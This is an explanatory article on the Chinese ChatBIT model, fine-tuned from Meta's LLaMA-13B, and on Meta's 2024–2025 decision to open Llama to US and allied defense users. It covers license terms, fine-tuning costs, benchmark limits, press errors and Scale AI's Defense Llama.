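# ChatBIT and Meta's Opening of Llama to US Defense

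## Llama, open weights and Meta's ban on military use before November 2024

Llama is a family of large language models (programs that generate text) from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Since 2023 Meta has let outsiders download these models and run them on their own computers, while most of its American rivals keep their models to themselves and sell access to them. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers in China had turned a Llama model into a military question-answering system called ChatBIT. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). On 4 November Meta announced that US defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama, an exception to its ban on military use. Politicians, companies and researchers have argued ever since about whether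 releasing models for download arms a country's adversaries. Much of that argument depends on what Meta gave away, on what terms, and what it could do about people who ignored them.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes a sequence of words, predicts the next one, and repeats this step until it has produced a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. During training, the model predicts the next word throughout a vast body of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions slightly. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files, a fairly short program that loads them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

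OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights, or trained parameters, of their best models on machines they control, and customers use the models over the internet. The company can log customers' questions, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) defines opening the weights as releasing them publicly, so that anyone can download, inspect and modify the model. The developer then can't log the questions people put to downloaded copies, cut off a user or recall the files. It also can't count on its safety measures lasting, because a user who can modify the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

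Open weights are valuable to a small laboratory because training a model from scratch takes so much computing. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the first generation, that Meta trained LLaMA-13B on 1 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of publicly available text. Reuters later named this 13-billion-parameter model as the base of ChatBIT. The training run took 135,168 hours of computing on A100 chips, a type of graphics processor (GPU) made for such work. That is just under three days on the 2,048 chips Meta used for its largest model. A laboratory with eight chips would need nearly two years, even if its first run succeeded. Meta needed more than single runs, and developing the whole family of models occupied its 2,048 chips for about five months. The finished LLaMA-13B runs on a single GPU.

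Fine-tuning skips nearly all of this. It starts from the finished weights and continues training on a small, specialized dataset, which adapts the model to the new material while preserving most of its general command of language. In one brief experiment, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned their 65-billion-parameter model on examples of instructions, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. Outsiders soon fine-tuned LLaMA models too. The makers of Vicuna, a public chatbot, used roughly 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Even at 2,000 tokens per conversation, that would be about one seven-thousandth of the text used to train LLaMA-13B.

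ChatBIT is still limited by its base model, LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with more than ten times as many parameters, on most benchmarks. But it scored only 46.9% on MMLU and solved 17.8% of a set of middle-school mathematics problems. Its training text probably contained little Chinese, because Touvron and colleagues removed non-English pages from the web crawl that supplied two thirds of that text, and the 20 languages of their Wikipedia sample all use Latin or Cyrillic script. LLaMA-13B is also much smaller than the open-weight model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), which has 816 billion parameters in total.

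### From approved researchers to general release

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) announced the model in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, under a noncommercial license for research. Meta would decide case by case whether to grant access to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Meta said it restricted access partly to prevent misuse.

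The arrangement lasted a week. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that on Friday, 3 March, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package. People who download a file through BitTorrent also share it with one another, so Meta had no single copy to take down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes a Meta spokesperson, who conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Meta said it would still continue open research, Fortune (2023) reported.

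From that week on, people could get the LLaMA-13B weights without Meta's approval, or without applying at all. A laboratory's use of the model is therefore not evidence that Meta gave it access.

With Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, Meta dropped the vetting of individual researchers. Meta (2023) counted more than 100,000 requests for access to the first generation, and it made the second free for research and commercial use, with downloads through Microsoft, Amazon and the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It also argued that openness is safer, since many outside developers can test a model and find its faults. The terms were looser than before, though hardly unconditional. Fortune (2023) drew attention to a clause under which any organization with more than 700 million monthly users had to seek a separate license from Meta, and to another that forbade using Llama 2 to improve rival language models.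 (Llama 2 also came in a 13-billion-parameter size. It is a different model from LLaMA-13B, with different terms, and the two are easy to confuse.)

Llama 3 followed in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July and Llama 3.2 on 25 September. Fortune (2024) judged that by the summer Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy. Meta made small changes to its terms over these releases but kept the 700-million-user clause. From Llama 3.1 on, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, users may train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. From Llama 3.2 on, Meta withheld its multimodal models, which take images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union. When Reuters published its story about ChatBIT, LLaMA-13B was twenty months old and several releases behind the latest version available for download.

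### The ban on military use

Press reports on ChatBIT quoted Meta's acceptable use policy, the list of forbidden uses that Meta has attached to the Llama license since Llama 2. Meta introduced that policy five months after it released the first LLaMA, so the policy doesn't show which terms applied to LLaMA-13B.

Meta's original license, the *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, already banned using, copying or modifying the software for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology". The same clause bans surveillance, including research on surveillance, and any commercial or production purpose. It also covers derivative works, including fine-tuned versions, and data that the model produces. Another clause excludes anyone on a US government list of restricted parties. The text is undated, but it grants rights only for non-commercial research, which matches the terms Meta announced in February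 2023 and no later release. The license therefore never allowed anyone to fine-tune LLaMA-13B for military work, regardless of Meta's later policy.

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has a longer ban. Users agree not to use the model for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", or for anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on arms exports. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* uses the same wording, and Meta kept the ban on military use, warfare and espionage for Llama 4 in 2025.

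The military ban stands by itself in the first license, but in the later policies it is one of several examples under a general prohibition on activities that risk death or bodily harm. The more natural reading of the later wording is that Meta meant to treat all military use as risky, and its decision to announce an explicit exception in November 2024 suggests that it read the policy this way too. A contractor could still try to argue that summarizing maintenance manuals for an air force is allowed because it carries no such risk. Neither version distinguishes between militaries, so on paper the ban applied to the US Air Force exactly as it applied to the PLA.

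### How the ban binds, and why Meta cannot see a breach

The ban is a term of a contract. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a user accepts the terms, including the acceptable use policy, by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative of it must also pass on the agreement. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the license, and the user must then delete the model. California law governs the agreement, and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

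The first LLaMA license was harsher. It ended automatically on any breach, and Meta could also cancel it at any time by giving notice. Under the license, use alone counts as acceptance, and someone who rejects the terms has no right to use the software. It is uncertain whether a court would hold a person to the contract if they took the leaked weights from BitTorrent and never clicked to accept the terms, but either way Meta had not given them permission for military work.

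None of this has much effect unless Meta learns of the breach, and it has no technical means of doing so. According to Meta's FAQ, the user of a downloaded model, or the user's supplier, decides where the model runs and who sees the data. Unless someone sends or publishes that data, "Meta cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs". Companies with military secrets to protect presumably see this as an advantage. Meta therefore depends on other people to report violations, and the Llama 3 policy gives an email address that anyone may use to do so. A published paper described ChatBIT, but if a laboratory had kept such a system secret, Meta would have had nothing to find.

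Even a breach that Meta knows about is hard to act on. Meta can terminate the license and demand that the user delete the files, but it cannot delete them itself or check that the user has done so. It could also sue in California, but a suit would probably be a much weaker threat to a military institute in Beijing than to a company with offices and assets in the United States. The ban therefore mainly restricted users who were inclined to obey it, including American defense contractors, and did little to stop the users whom Meta's critics in Washington had in mind.

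### The quarrel over "open source"

Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, disagrees. Under that definition, a license may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavor. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative found that Llama 2's license fails both requirements, because it limits use by very large companies and forbids a list of uses. The organization reached the same conclusion about the third generation of Llama in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

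Meyer (2024) reports in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that many in the wider open-source community also object that Meta does not disclose its training data. In its FAQ, Meta answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" with neither yes nor no, and describes the terms as a "bespoke commercial license". "Open weights" is the more exact name for what Meta released.

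A license that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition cannot forbid military use, because the definition rules out every restriction on the field of use. Meta therefore had to choose between a ban on military use and a true open-source license, and for Llama it chose the ban. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the documentation for a small open-weight model of August 2026, lists the model's license as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no list of forbidden uses. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, calling this "a true open source licence", though she added that Meta had released only the weights and not the training data or code. Export law may still restrict a military laboratory that fine-tunes Muse Glimmer, but the license does not ban military use.

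## What the ChatBIT researchers built and what Reuters reported

In June 2024, more than four months before Reuters reported on ChatBIT, its developers described it in a seven-page article in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on dialogues about military subjects and that the resulting model scored higher on military questions than a public chatbot of the same size. Press coverage made this modest claim sound larger, and two factual errors in that coverage still circulate.

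### The authors and their aim

Three of the six authors, including the first author, Zhang Huaping, work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and a fourth works at Minzu University. The other two are from the Academy of Military Science (AMS), Geng Guotong from its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei from its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The paper's only listed funding is a grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian body. The work looks like a university group's project in which military researchers took part.

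The history of the name supports the same conclusion. "BIT" presumably stands for the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Zhang's group was using the name before the military paper came out. *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests ChatGPT and ends with a short progress report on "our ChatBIT".

The group had also been collecting examples of ChatGPT's mistakes. *ChatGPT Performance Evaluation on Chinese Language and Risk Measures* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2023) tested ChatGPT on nine Chinese datasets in March 2023, with money from the same Beijing grant and a second fund. ChatGPT did well at judging whether a review was positive or negative, and badly at questions it had to answer from memory. On one set of these questions it got 16.47% right, against 24.12% for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Asked which Chinese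 woman first played in the American women's basketball league, it named Yao Ming, who is a man. Asked about Zhang Huaping, it made up a nanomaterials researcher at a different university.

Invented answers of this kind, called hallucinations, are a serious problem for intelligence analysts. Zhang and colleagues say they built ChatBIT because existing models hallucinate too much for direct use in open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from publicly available material. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a November 2023 article in which researchers at Geng's center regretted that nobody had designed a language model for defense science and technology intelligence, and that there was too little text to train one on.

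To fill the gap, Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them.

### What the scores measure

The paper's abstract compares ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B, which has the same base model but was trained on general ChatGPT conversations. This makes Vicuna-13B a sensible choice for isolating the effect of the military data. ChatBIT scored higher on all four metrics.

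| Score | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences in the model's answer, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the reference answer | 2.3909 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words that the two answers share | 3.2079 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of adjacent words that the two answers share | 2.2562 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that occurs in both answers in the same order, gaps allowed | 1.5939 |

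For all four, someone first writes a reference answer to each test question. The model then answers the question, and a program counts how much of the wording the two answers share. BLEU combines its counts in a formula,

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE works mainly in the other direction and asks how much of the reference turns up in the answer. Leads above 1 only make sense if the scores run from 0 to 100, so ChatBIT's advantage was between about one and a half and three points. The abstract gives the leads without the scores themselves, and a lead of 2.4 means more over a score of 5 than over a score of 40.

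None of these programs checks whether an answer is true. Suppose the reference is "the laboratory studies drone software". The false answer "the laboratory studies tank software" matches four of the five words, so it scores 80 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and 50 on ROUGE-2. A correct paraphrase, such as "its staff write code for unmanned aircraft", matches no words and scores zero on all three. (Plain BLEU gives both answers zero, because neither contains a four-word sequence from the reference.) The problem is usually somewhat smaller for long answers, because a model that is accurate on the subject tends to use the right terms. But Zhang and colleagues set out to reduce invented answers, and an invented answer in the expected phrasing scores well on these tests. The scores are therefore not enough to support their conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

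ChatBIT was also likely to win because its developers had trained it on the subject of the test, and Vicuna's had not. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), which concerns the same technique in the US Army, describes more knowledge of the target domain as the normal result of successful fine-tuning. Part of the lead may not reflect military knowledge. LLaMA-13B's training data suggest that it was trained on little Chinese, so 100,000 Chinese dialogues on almost any subject would probably have helped it answer Chinese questions. (The dialogues were presumably in Chinese, given the researchers and the journal.) If the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, ChatBIT had also learned the length and style of the reference answers. A copy of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on ordinary Chinese dialogues, or a strong Chinese model,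 would have been a more informative comparison than Vicuna.

The paper's sample answers bear more directly on accuracy. Sunny Cheung (2024) describes two of them in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna-13B answered incorrectly. Asked how to measure a weapon's contribution to combat power, ChatBIT gave a detailed answer and Vicuna-13B a superficial one. These results are encouraging for the developers, but they come from only two examples, which the developers picked.

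### What the training cost

Zhang and colleagues needed very little computing for this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes $6 \times N \times D$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct the model.

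If a dialogue averages 500 tokens, which is a guess, 100,000 dialogues contain 50 million tokens. One training pass through them then takes 6 × 13 billion × 50 million, or about $4 \times 10^{18}$, operations. Meta's original training on 1 trillion tokens took about $8 \times 10^{22}$, or 20,000 times as many. According to figures from Touvron and colleagues, that run would have taken more than 15 years on a single A100 chip. At the same speed, one pass through the military dialogues would take about seven hours.

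Real fine-tuning is less efficient than that, and developers often go through their data several times. LMSYS trained Vicuna on 70,000 conversations in one day with eight A100s, or 192 GPU-hours, for around $300, according to its announcement post, *Vicuna* (2023). At the same cost per dialogue, training ChatBIT would have cost about $430. Zhang and colleagues may have spent less, because Cheung cites their paper when describing low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains only some small matrices added to them. Even at ten times the estimated cost, a university department could afford the training.

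Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the paper's dataset of 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. She also questioned what new capabilities the researchers had achieved. Pomfret and Pang reported her comments in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, published by Reuters on 1 November 2024.

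The proportion is about right, since 50 million tokens are one part in 20,000 of what Meta used for LLaMA-13B. But fine-tuning builds on the base model's training, so the dialogues added to Meta's trillion tokens. A small dataset can also make a model much more useful. When the Vicuna team had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions, LLaMA-13B scored 513 points and Vicuna-13B, which was fine-tuned on fewer conversations than ChatBIT was, scored 694. The argument is also awkward for Meta, because if the Chinese researchers added little, more of ChatBIT's ability came from the weights Meta had trained.

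Pineau's doubt about capabilities is better founded. Fine-tuning on 100,000 dialogues can teach a model vocabulary, some facts and a manner of answering. It is unlikely to make a model that failed most middle-school mathematics problems able to plan military operations, and Zhang and colleagues published no test of such an ability.

### The Reuters report and two errors in it

Pomfret and Pang described ChatBIT as a military tool for gathering and processing intelligence and informing operational decisions. Cheung, whose article came out the same day, told Reuters that this was the first "substantial evidence" that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta introduced that policy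 with Llama 2, but LLaMA-13B's license also banned military use. John Supple, a Pentagon spokesman, said the Department of Defense would keep monitoring its competitors' capabilities. China's Defense Ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not reply to Reuters, which could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities.

The early text of the report named the wrong base model. Pomfret and Pang wrote that the researchers had used "Llama 2 13B" and that Meta had released it in February 2023, but the February model was the first LLaMA, and Llama 2 came out in July. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B in both their Chinese and English abstracts. On 2 November The Japan Times (2024) printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B", which looks like a half-finished correction. A later version, which survives in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, has "an earlier Llama 13B" and doesn't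 mention Llama 2. By then the mistake had spread. GZERO Media wrote that the researchers had used Llama 2, "first released in February 2023". Cheung made a similar slip, calling the 13-billion-parameter model a derivative of Llama 2 while citing the paper and the training data of the first LLaMA.

The difference affects what Meta had allowed, because Meta offered Llama 2 to the general public but LLaMA-13B only to approved researchers. A reader who thinks the Chinese team used Llama 2 will look up the wrong license and probably assume that Meta permitted the team to download the model.

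The other error is to read the 90% figure as ChatBIT's own score, or to conclude from it that ChatBIT must exceed 90% of GPT-4's performance. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's "ChatGPT-4". Cheung more clearly attributes the figure to Vicuna, which "allegedly" reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance.

Even that misreads the LMSYS post of 30 March 2023, in which GPT-4 was the judge and not a competitor. The Vicuna team prepared ten questions in each of eight categories, such as role-play, estimation and coding, and collected answers from five chatbots. For each question, they showed GPT-4 Vicuna's answer next to a rival's and had it score both out of 10. Vicuna totalled 638 points against ChatGPT's 693, which is 92%, and 655.5 against 664 for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The team treated ChatGPT and GPT-4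 as different systems, but the post's title, "An Open-Source Chatbot Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality", makes them easy to confuse. The team used the asterisk to warn that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific", and added that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about code and mathematics.

Combining the two tests does not produce a grade for ChatBIT. GPT-4 scored Vicuna on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail over 80 general questions, while Zhang and colleagues counted shared words in answers about military matters. A lead of two or three points on their test does not show how ChatBIT would compare with ChatGPT, let alone GPT-4.

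### Whether the PLA used it

No published evidence shows that the PLA ever put ChatBIT into service, and Pomfret and Pang noted that the researchers did not specify whether it had. In the passage that Reuters translated, Zhang and colleagues write that, after technical refinement, they expect to apply ChatBIT to intelligence analysis and to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Cheung reports that the AMS authors considered the model ready for deployment in question answering, situational analysis and operational support, but this is the developers' opinion of their own product. Haver warns that organizations developing or selling such tools in China probably have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work.

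Later writers have nonetheless treated ChatBIT's intended use as actual use. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national AI models, lists ChatBIT among defense applications and describes it as a model that "has been utilized" for open-source intelligence. Armies don't usually announce which software their analysts use, so the PLA may have tried it without anyone outside knowing.

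Interest in the idea continued. Haver found a patent application that Geng and others at the Military Science Information Research Center filed in December 2024, a month after the Reuters report. It proposes fine-tuning a general language model to write accurate Chinese news briefs from English-language websites, and it mentions Llama as one of several possible base models, most of the others Chinese. A patent application describes a method but does not show whether anyone has adopted it.

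### Other Chinese studies with Llama

Cheung's claim of systematic interest is based on more than ChatBIT. Researchers at two of China's large defense companies and in its police had also published work using Llama. Both companies used Llama 2, the model that early reports wrongly said ChatBIT used.

The work with the clearest numerical result came from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned defense conglomerate. Its researchers studied how an aircraft in combat can protect itself by jamming enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the general settings for the jamming, and a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, made quick adjustments as the opponent maneuvered. This is a more military use of a language model than answering questions about American laboratories. In one simulation, according to Cheung, the combination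 raised the reward by about 25 to 31%. The reward is a score that the researchers define themselves, with points for desirable events in the simulated fight, so a 25% gain doesn't mean that 25% more aircraft would survive. A simulated radar may also be easier to jam than a real one.

Researchers at a science institute of the China North Industries Group (NORINCO), an arms maker under US sanctions, worked on computer-generated forces, the simulated troops and vehicles that soldiers face in training exercises. They wanted a language model such as Llama 2 to give these forces plans and varied behavior, so that the simulated enemy would react to terrain and to the other side's moves instead of following a fixed script. Cheung suggests that this could make PLA training more realistic, but reports no measured improvement.

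The police studies dealt with more routine work. Researchers looked at using Llama to extract information from reports, summarize incidents and sort them by type, so that officers could spend more time in the field. They also thought it could help search social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records. Pomfret and Pang mention a June 2024 paper on such "intelligence policing", and Cheung names Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, as one place where the methods were being studied. The heading of that section of Cheung's article describes the Llama-based models as "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but the text below it describes research in both fields.

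## Meta opens Llama to US and allied defense

On Monday, 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters published its ChatBIT story, Meta announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Llama, despite the ban on military use in its terms.

### What Clegg announced

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced in a blog post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to private companies supporting their work. He named 14 partners. Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI sell weapons or software to the armed forces. Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen, Deloitte and Leidos are consultancies and government contractors. Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake are cloud and software companies.

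Most of the uses Clegg described were office work. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could find faults faster and return planes to service. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Amazon and Microsoft hosted the models on secure clouds for sensitive data. Scale AI's project was closer to combat. The company was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg also wrote that language models could help track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defenses, but he named no one using Llama for either.

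Clegg also expects the world to settle on a common open standard as open models improve and spread, just as it did with the operating systems Linux and Android. He said this standard would become part of infrastructure, manufacturing and finance, and would emerge "whether the United States engages or not". With China investing heavily in its own open models, he argued that America and other democracies should want American models to become the standard.

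The comparison with Linux is the weak point. Companies write programs for a particular operating system, and moving them to another is expensive. Replacing one language model with another is often much easier, though a user who has fine-tuned the old model must repeat that work. Even if Clegg is right about the standard, his argument supports publishing American models in general. A military exception adds little to it, since an agency using Llama on a classified network does little to spread it around the world. The argument makes more sense as a message to officials who were deciding whether to restrict open models.

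### How the exception works

Meta changed who had permission but left the ban in its public rules. The Deccan Herald described the move as an exception to the acceptable use policy. Meta kept the ban in its policy for Llama 4 in 2025, and the Llama 3 policy was still on its website in August 2026.

Zena Assaad (2024) wrote in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. There is probably no legal conflict, because the policy binds the people who accept Meta's license, and the owner of a work can generally permit one user to do what the standard license forbids.

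Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how to request such permission. A researcher, university, government agency or government partner whose intended use is prohibited, or unclear under the rules, emails Meta a detailed request, which Meta considers "on a case-by-case basis". The FAQ gives no criteria and doesn't list the exceptions Meta has granted, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a particular military user has permission. It is also unclear whether a contractor that Clegg did not name has to apply. His wording suggests that everyone who supports the agencies' work has permission, while the FAQ suggests that Meta decides each case individually, so a cautious contractor would write to Meta first.

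The exception also covered some US allies. On the day of Clegg's post, a Meta spokesperson said the company would share Llama with the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### Whether Meta was answering Reuters

The timing suggests that the announcement may have been a response to the ChatBIT story, which Reuters had published three days earlier. In a report carried by the Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of the company said that Meta's executives had been worried about harsh regulation of open-source AI, and according to the report, the Reuters story heightened those fears. Meta also knew about the story before it ran, because Reuters had obtained comment from the company.

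But Meta can't have built the program itself in a few days. Lockheed Martin and Scale AI published their own announcements on 4 November, each with a quotation from a Meta executive, and coordinating that with 14 partners over a weekend would have been difficult. The projects were older still. Lockheed Martin (2024) had already put Llama into LMText Navigator, an internal tool for processing large quantities of data, and more than 40,000 of its American employees were using the tool. (Some of them may have started before Lockheed added Llama.)

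Defense Llama, Scale AI's military version of Llama 3, also predates the Reuters story. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* reports that the company fine-tuned it "over the last year". Scale can't have spent a full year working on Llama 3, because Meta had released it less than seven months earlier. Scale may have started with another model, or the phrase may be imprecise. Some users in military commands already had access to the finished model on the day of the announcement.

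Meta had other reasons to act that autumn. In October the White House issued a national security memorandum directing the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI more urgently. Meta's rivals were also looking for the same customers. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) appeared two weeks before the Reuters story. OpenAI announced a limited ChatGPT partnership with the Defense Department on the same Monday as Meta, and Anthropic said later in the month that it would supply US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon.

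It is well established that Meta's partners were preparing military uses of Llama before 1 November. The evidence for how the Reuters story affected Meta's executives comes from two anonymous sources, who described heightened fear but did not describe a decision. The claims that Meta brought the announcement forward or worded it to answer Reuters are inferences. The one about wording is more plausible, since Clegg devoted several paragraphs to competition with China and did not mention ChatBIT. Dated agreements between Meta and its partners would help settle the matter, but neither side has published any.

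### Defense Llama

Defense Llama is the best documented of the projects Clegg mentioned. Its developer, Scale AI, was then valued at about $14 billion and had held contracts with the US Army and Air Force since 2020. Scale AI reports in *Defense Llama* (2024) that it trained the model on a "vast dataset" that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the law of war) and policies meant to match the Defense Department's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI.

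Scale trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example questions paired with good answers. For tone, it used reinforcement learning with human feedback, which moves a model toward the answers people prefer. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that his team took the model's responses and supplied the kind they would have preferred, following style guides the intelligence agencies already used. Scale also trained the model to answer military questions that general-purpose models decline.

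Scale offers Defense Llama only in controlled government environments, inside its own platform, Donovan, so the public can't download it. Tadross would not say which classified networks carried it or which units used it. He expected it to let fewer people at a headquarters search more data and decide faster.

Scale advertised the model with a sample exchange in which a user asks it to choose a weapon to destroy a building while limiting harm to civilians nearby. The Intercept showed the exchange to several specialists, who criticized the model's answer. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that it "completely fails" and that no American targeting team would use a language model this way. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors in it and said that advice was worthless without more information about the building. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs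 the consultancy Armament Research Services, considered the answer so generic that it would be useful to almost no one. He thought it would be more dangerous if used by a non-specialist, who would be less likely to question its technical errors.

Scale replied that the image was never meant to show what the deployed model does. Its spokesperson, Heather Horniak, said the image only illustrated that a language model customized for defense can respond to military questions. She called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as real output. The company then added the caption "for demo purposes only". Meta declined to comment.

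The reply is fair, because an advertisement is not a test of the product, but it leaves very little evidence that the product is good. Scale had given DefenseScoop a live demonstration with a similar question about an airstrike and another about Iran's tactics. Tadross vouched for the answer on Iran, but nobody independent checked either answer. Scale did not tell The Intercept whether its customers use the model the way the advertisement shows.

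Like Scale, ChatBIT's developers fine-tuned a Llama model on military text, though an older one, and pointed to two good answers they had chosen themselves. They published slightly more evidence than Scale did, since they scored their model against a named rival. Defense Llama is probably more capable, mainly because Llama 3 is a much stronger base than LLaMA-13B. Neither developer has published a test in which soldiers or analysts did their work better with the model than without it. The clear difference between the projects is that Meta endorsed Scale's work and called the Chinese work unauthorized.

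### Users, governments and responsibility

Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, objected on behalf of Llama's everyday users. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger have AI features that run on Llama. Companies often train their models on what users type, she wrote, and it was unclear whether Llama's users could opt out. Someone who asks Instagram for a caption may therefore be contributing to a military program without knowing it.

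The technical part of this objection is weaker than it looks. Assaad describes models like Llama as improving through a feedback loop with their users, but a downloaded model does not learn from what people type into Instagram, because its weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. Data from Meta's apps could reach an army only if Meta used them to train a later version and the army adopted that version. Meta has not disclosed enough about its training data to rule this out. The moral part of the objection does not depend on data. Outside developers test Llama, find its faults and build tools for it, and Clegg counted their contributions among the benefits of open source. Some of them might not have helped if they had known that the military would benefit.

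She also warned that openness makes software fragile. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some volunteers altered open-source programs to display anti-war messages or delete files on Russian and Belarusian computers. Nobody outside Meta can alter Meta's original weights, and an army can keep a fixed copy. The programs that run the model are more vulnerable to such changes because many depend on outside contributors. Publication also lets an adversary search the base model for weaknesses that a military version may share.

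Meta describes the uses it supports as "responsible and ethical". Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security have a responsibility to follow international law and the principles of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and many of its allies have endorsed. This makes governments responsible for compliance, and Meta can't see how they use downloaded copies.

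### More allies in 2025

In September 2025 Meta extended the exception again, to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the extension in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* and wrote that the company would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government".

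Kaplan made a more practical case for Llama than Clegg had. A government can download the model and run it without sending sensitive data through another company. It can fine-tune it on its own secret data, host it at various classification levels and put it on devices in the field. His list of partners had grown to 19, and the additions included Google Cloud, AMD and several smaller defense companies.

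Kaplan reported few results. Meta was working with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command on a pilot project to speed up routine repairs with AI and augmented reality, and with Anduril on wearable equipment for soldiers. The new access may also have been incomplete for companies based in the European Union, because he did not say whether the exception lifted Meta's restriction on its multimodal models there.

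### Llama and its successors in late 2026

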